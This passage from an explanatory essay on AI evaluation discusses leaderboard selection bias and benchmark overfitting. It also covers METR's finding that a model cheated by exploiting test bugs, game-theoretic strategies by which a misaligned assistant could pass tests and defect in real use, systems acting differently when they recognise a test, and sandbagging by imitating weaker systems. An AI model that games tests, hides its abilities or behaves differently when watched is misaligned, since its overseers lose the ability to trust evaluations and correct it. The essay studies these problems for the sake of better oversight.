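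The guessing game works even if the tester can't judge outputs, because she only has to compare the seller's guess with her coin. But it shows only that the data are unusual, not that they are good. Without a competent reviewer, committed sampling reveals only whether the agent has changed or withheld a selected item. Secret challenges and adaptive audits need a score for every case, so a tester who can't judge outputs has to use cases whose correct answers she already knows.

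If judging is possible but expensive, an adaptive audit may need only a few judgements. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (Black and Ye, 2025) studies another way to reduce the number of judgements. The tester has a large pool of samples that are cheap to collect, of which perhaps only 1% are relevant, and pays an expert to say whether a given sample is relevant. In an audit, the expert might instead say whether an output is a failure, and the tester could then find out whether failures are spread evenly over n kinds of task without having every output judged.

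The tester can reduce the number of expert checks by collecting more samples and choosing carefully which to check. Doubling the number of samples halves the number of checks needed to test whether a distribution over n values is uniform, and cuts it to a quarter when testing whether two distributions are the same. Once the number of samples is proportional to n, the number of checks no longer depends on n. Black and Ye prove that, with fewer samples than this, no method can use substantially fewer checks. Their uniformity test also works against an adversary that adapts the irrelevant samples to the relevant ones, though it is then less efficient by a logarithmic factor.

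However, collecting extra samples doesn't reduce the number of checks a tester needs to estimate a simple rate, such as a failure rate. If a share λ of the pool is relevant, estimating a rate among the relevant samples to within ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²λ) checks, however large the pool is. If 1% of the pool is relevant and the tester wants a precision of five percentage points, this is about 40,000 checks, up to a constant factor.

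## What AI evaluations show about curated evidence

In AI evaluation, the agent may be a developer, who can choose which results the public sees, or the AI system itself, which may behave differently when tested. Developers are easier to study because their choices sometimes leave traces in public data.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by having users type a request, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines datasets covering two million of these contests, 243 models and 42 developers. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

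"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several variants of a model in private and publish only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten private variants, Reka, a small company, tested one, and university laboratories tested none.

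Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if the variants are identical, because each score depends partly on luck in the voting. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But discarding the lower score lets a developer benefit from luck alone. If those are 95% margins and the errors are roughly normal, the best of 27 identical copies will score a little over 20 points too high on average.

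Real variants also differ in quality, which gives the developer a wider range of scores to choose from. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. For larger numbers of variants, the paper relies on simulation, and its figures conflict. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

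### What fresh votes can correct

LMArena's operators first answered that they publish a score only for the model that a developer releases. Simon Willison objected on his weblog that a developer can still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest. In a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argued that the selection bias vanishes rapidly as new votes come in. The operators promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. They also said they would mark a released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. According to The Decoder, they disputed that submitting several variants automatically brings an advantage.

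The operators are right about luck, because nobody has selected the votes that arrive after release, and a score based only on those votes has no selection bias. If the site pools old and new votes, some bias remains, and adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would only halve it. The threshold of ten is also generous, because a developer who tests exactly ten identical copies avoids the provisional label and still gains about 16 points on average, not much less than with 27.

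A variant that really does suit the site's voters better than the others will keep its high score on fresh votes. The score is then a fair measure of what those voters like, but it misleads a reader who takes it as a measure of general quality. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its success rate on a test made of Arena-style requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Private variants help developers collect such data, because each one receives requests from users.

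Under LMArena's leaderboard policy, updated in September 2025, the ranking will include only generally available models, and a public log will record changes to the method. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time and permanent publication of every score. If the site published every score, readers could count the attempts behind each result and allow for them, which the sceptical reader in Gao's model cannot do.

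### Training for the test

A developer can also make a test misleading without hiding any results, by building a system that does well on the tested tasks and neglects the rest. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study this in a model where the tester knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. She announces how she will choose and score the test tasks, and the developer then builds the system it expects to score best. If she publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to improve on any other task. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any such list, society would in some circumstances have been better off with a different system.

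The tester can do better if she keeps her list private and draws one task from it at random. The developer then prepares for every task it thinks she might know, including some she has never heard of. The loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's expectations and the true importance of the tasks, where B is the largest difference that the choice of system can make to any task's score. The loss never exceeds B anyway, so this guarantee is useful only if the distance is below 25%.

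A tester would normally prefer to use several tasks per round because the score from a single task is noisy, but each task she uses reveals more about her list to the developer. Suppose there are 400 tasks and the developer's initial expectations match what matters to society. After the tester has revealed m tasks, the limit on the loss is 4B·m/(m + 400), which reaches B after about 133 tasks, so the guarantee lasts for about 133 rounds at one task per round. Using eight tasks per round cuts the variance of the score to roughly an eighth, but the guarantee is gone after 17 rounds.

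To keep the developer's incentives right for longer, the tester has to keep finding tasks she has missed, for example through user complaints. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of testing, using 48 AI systems' results on a large collection of exam questions. The loss from specialisation kept growing when the tester never corrected her list, but rose and then fell when she corrected it regularly. The worst policy was to publish many tasks and seldom update them, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. Private tests also have a drawback, because outsiders can't easily check them.

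### Three results from the same runs

Even when a tester has all the outputs, her verdict can depend on how she counts them. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

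| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a system succeeds honestly in 50 of 100 runs, fails in 30 and cheats in 20, its success rate is 50% if the tester counts the cheating runs as failures, 62.5% if the tester drops them, and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. The choice of rule had a much larger effect on the time horizon, partly because dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

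The safest rule depends on which mistake the tester wants to avoid. In the quantum experiments, the claim was that a device performs well, so counting discarded rounds as failures protected the tester. But when a tester wants to know whether an AI system is too capable to release safely, counting cheating as failure makes the system look less capable, so the cautious rule is to count it as success. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Instead, it used the long-term trend and other test results supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the system's abilities were not far beyond the state of the art.

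OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it understood the review was only to protect confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If developers can block unfavourable evaluations, the public sees only a selection and can't tell how many are missing.

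### A game between a company and its system

Kovařík and colleagues treat the AI system itself as the strategic party. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests. If the company finds no insecure code, it releases the assistant, which people then use 10,000 times. The system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. In each test or use, it can comply by writing secure code or defect by writing insecure code. An aligned system aims to comply. A misaligned one receives a payoff of 1 each time it defects in real use, a smaller payoff u each time it complies in real use, and nothing if the company rejects it. The game applies even if the system has no desires, as long as it behaves as if it were maximising these payoffs.

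Suppose first that the system can't tell tests from real use and remembers nothing between tasks. It then has to defect with the same probability p in both. If u is zero, its expected payoff is 10,000 · p · (1 − p)^1000, which is highest when p is 1/1,001. At that value of p, it passes all the tests 37% of the time, and when it does, it defects about ten times in 10,000 uses.

After a clean record, the company should still think there is a 27% chance that the system is misaligned. In the earlier example, where the defection rate was fixed at 1%, the chance was below 1 in 20,000. More tests hardly change the 27%, because the system responds by defecting less often, but they reduce the harm. With 10,000 tests, a misaligned system still passes 37% of the time, but it defects only about once in 10,000 uses. The company therefore can't certify that its system is aligned, only that its failure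 rate is low, which may be all its users need.

The result is very sensitive to u. If complying in real use is worth even a thousandth as much to the system as defecting, it does best by never defecting, because defecting is too risky with 1,000 tests.

This deterrent works only against harm that the company can recognise. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, called "pretend", which does some harm but looks the same as compliance. A misaligned system gains less from pretending than from open defection, but more than from complying, so it never complies. By the same calculation as before, if pretending is worth at least a thousandth as much as open defection, the system always pretends and passes every test. The company then has to get better at recognising harm, because more tests of the same kind don't help.

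Tests can also fail if real use sometimes contains a sign that never appears in a test. A misaligned system can then pass every test by defecting only when it sees the sign. If u is zero and the system can't otherwise tell tests from real use, this is its best strategy whenever the sign appears in more than about one use in 1,000. If the sign appears in 1% of uses, the company sees a perfect test record, followed by about 100 defections. Extra tests make waiting for the sign more attractive, because they make defecting without it riskier.

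The company is better off if tests often contain a recognisable sign and real use rarely does. A system that sees no sign is then probably in real use, so it may defect. A test that happens to contain no sign can therefore catch it. Kovařík and colleagues present these models as illustrations and warn against reading their numbers as predictions. In general, the value of extra tests depends on what the system can recognise, which the tester may not know.

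### Systems that no behavioural test can separate

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem as a theorem. It assumes that the tester observes behaviour in only a limited set of situations, that the system's behaviour may depend on cues correlated with testing, and that two possible systems behave identically in all the tested situations, whatever cues appear there, but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test that relies only on behaviour in the tested situations can tell the two systems apart.

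The proof uses the fact that the probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's questions and the system's answers. Both systems give each answer with the same probability, so they produce every record with the same probability, and more records will not help the tester tell them apart. The same problem arose in the example of two trials and one report.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that two such systems exist. Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained a small language model to behave this way, which shows that the assumption can hold but not how often ordinary training produces such systems. Tests are still quite useful despite the theorem, since they can find faults and measure behaviour in the situations they cover, but they can't establish that the system will behave the same way everywhere.

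Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and use, based on how much information the system's cues carry about which of the two it is in. The guessing game from the previous section gives a simple version for a single response. If tests and real uses are equally common and the system could tell them apart with accuracy a at best, its failure rates in the two can differ by at most 2a − 1. If a is 60%, a system that fails 1% of its tests could fail up to 21% of the time in use. To rule out a 10% failure rate in use for this system, a tester would need to know that a was below 54.5%.

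A system can also become more accurate at recognising a test over a long interaction. If it receives 25 independent cues, each right 60% of the time, going with the majority will give the right answer about 85% of the time. Making each test question look realistic may therefore not be enough if the test as a whole has a recognisable pattern.

One response is to train the system to ignore such cues. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tried this on models with three kinds of fault that appeared only in certain contexts. The training penalised a model if a simple program could read from its internal state which context it was in. This reduced the faults without measurably harming usefulness, but the results varied between models, and stronger training sometimes let a fault return. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes context-dependent behaviour harder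 but can't guarantee that it is gone.

### Claims of ability and inability

Some tests measure what a system can do rather than how often it fails. For these, Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, finds that a tester who can tell two things apart can refute an agent's false claim that it can too, but that no test of the agent's behaviour can refute a false claim that it can't.

Suppose a tester shows an AI system two nearly identical programs, one secure and one insecure, and asks which is which. If the system can't tell them apart, its answer can't depend on which program it sees. A system that always gives the same answer will be wrong about one of them. A system that guesses may be right by luck, but if the tester presents the programs 20 times in random order, it has only about one chance in a million of being right every time, so the test will almost certainly expose a false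 claim of ability.

Now suppose the system can tell the programs apart but claims it can't. It can call both programs secure every time, as a system without the ability might, so the tester sees what she would see if the claim were true. The asymmetry arises because an agent can ignore a difference it detects but can't respond to one it doesn't detect. This matches the ordering of AI systems by capability that Bergemann and colleagues assume.

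Mahran shows that a tester who treats poor results as a sign of concealment can do worse than chance at detecting it. If she tries every case, any system that honestly misses a distinction she can draw will fail somewhere, and she will suspect it. But a system that hides its extra abilities by behaving exactly like one with abilities equal to hers will pass every case.

The result does not show that concealment is easy. Perfect imitation requires the system to know how a weaker system would behave and to reproduce that behaviour, and Mahran's theory leaves open whether real systems can do this. The theory also assumes that the system carries no memory from one question to the next. A tester may be able to detect imperfect imitation, but this would show only that the system differs from the weaker one, not that it is hiding something. The tester can also use evidence the system doesn't control,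 such as an independent log of its actions. A second monitor helps only if it can detect differences the first one misses.

A test can directly support a certificate that a system is acceptable because it has some ability, but if the system is acceptable because it lacks a dangerous ability, the certificate also depends on whether the system tried. METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement is a claim of inability, so scores alone could not have established it, even if the three ways of counting had agreed.

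### Whether the tested behaviour is the behaviour that matters

All the results on safety margins assume that the reported outputs come from the same behaviour that users will meet. Under that assumption, the system's failure rate limits what a curating agent can report. If the system behaves differently under test, the limit applies only to its test behaviour. The effects of curation and of behaving differently under test can also add up. If the agent chooses which of two outputs to report, the system could fail 10% of the time in tests while the reported failure rate is 1%. If the system can also recognise tests with 60% accuracy, it could fail up to 30% of the time in use.

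There is some evidence against the assumption. Santos-Grueiro's *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* cites Needham and colleagues, who found that current language models can distinguish tests from real use significantly better than chance. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. But a model's ability to recognise a test only limits how far its behaviour could change, and doesn't show that it does change. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a record in which an earlier system, Claude 3.7, recognised a test, considered giving wrong answers and then gave the right ones.

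METR also thinks that more dangerous tendencies in GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have come to light, because the model's faults were fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use found relevant incidents, which OpenAI shared. But METR might worry more if future systems showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says that determining whether such a system had improved or had become better at hiding its faults would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

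On this evidence, the assumption is reasonable when the system is poor at recognising tests or the tester hides her challenges among real uses. It is much harder to defend for a capable system in a recognisable test, particularly if accepting the system depends on a claim that it can't do something. A wider safety margin can compensate for a small difference between how the system behaves in tests and in real use, but the tester needs independent reason to believe the difference is small.

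She can look for that reason in what happens after release. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) considers pairs of AI agent updates that look identical in every pre-release record, but one turns out to be safe and the other harmful. If a rule based only on those records abstains with probability r, it must be wrong at least (1 − r)/2 of the time on one of the two updates. A rule that abstains 20% of the time therefore has an error rate of at least 40% on one of them. Behera and Payal built 272 simulated pairs, and none of their nine decision rules could separate the safe update from the harmful one.

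A monitor then received fresh data on how often each group of users suffered harm after the update. With 20,000 attempted observations, it classified all 272 pairs correctly, where a pair counted as correct if the monitor gave the right answer in at least 16 of 20 simulated runs. A harder set of simulations varied the size of the safety margin, the share of users in the affected group and the share of outcomes that the monitor could see. Only four of the 18 combinations allowed reliable decisions within 20,000 observations.

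Rare groups are the main difficulty. If a group makes up 2% of users, 20,000 observations include only about 400 from it. With two groups and an overall error level of 5%, the monitor's formula then gives a margin of about 14 percentage points on either side of the estimated harm rate, which is too wide to detect a ten-point difference. The method also assumes that each group's harm rate stays constant and that missing outcomes are no more harmful than recorded ones. If users or developers can choose which harms to report, the evidence is again curated. And because the method needs results from real use, some users have to bear the risk before the tester can reach a verdict.
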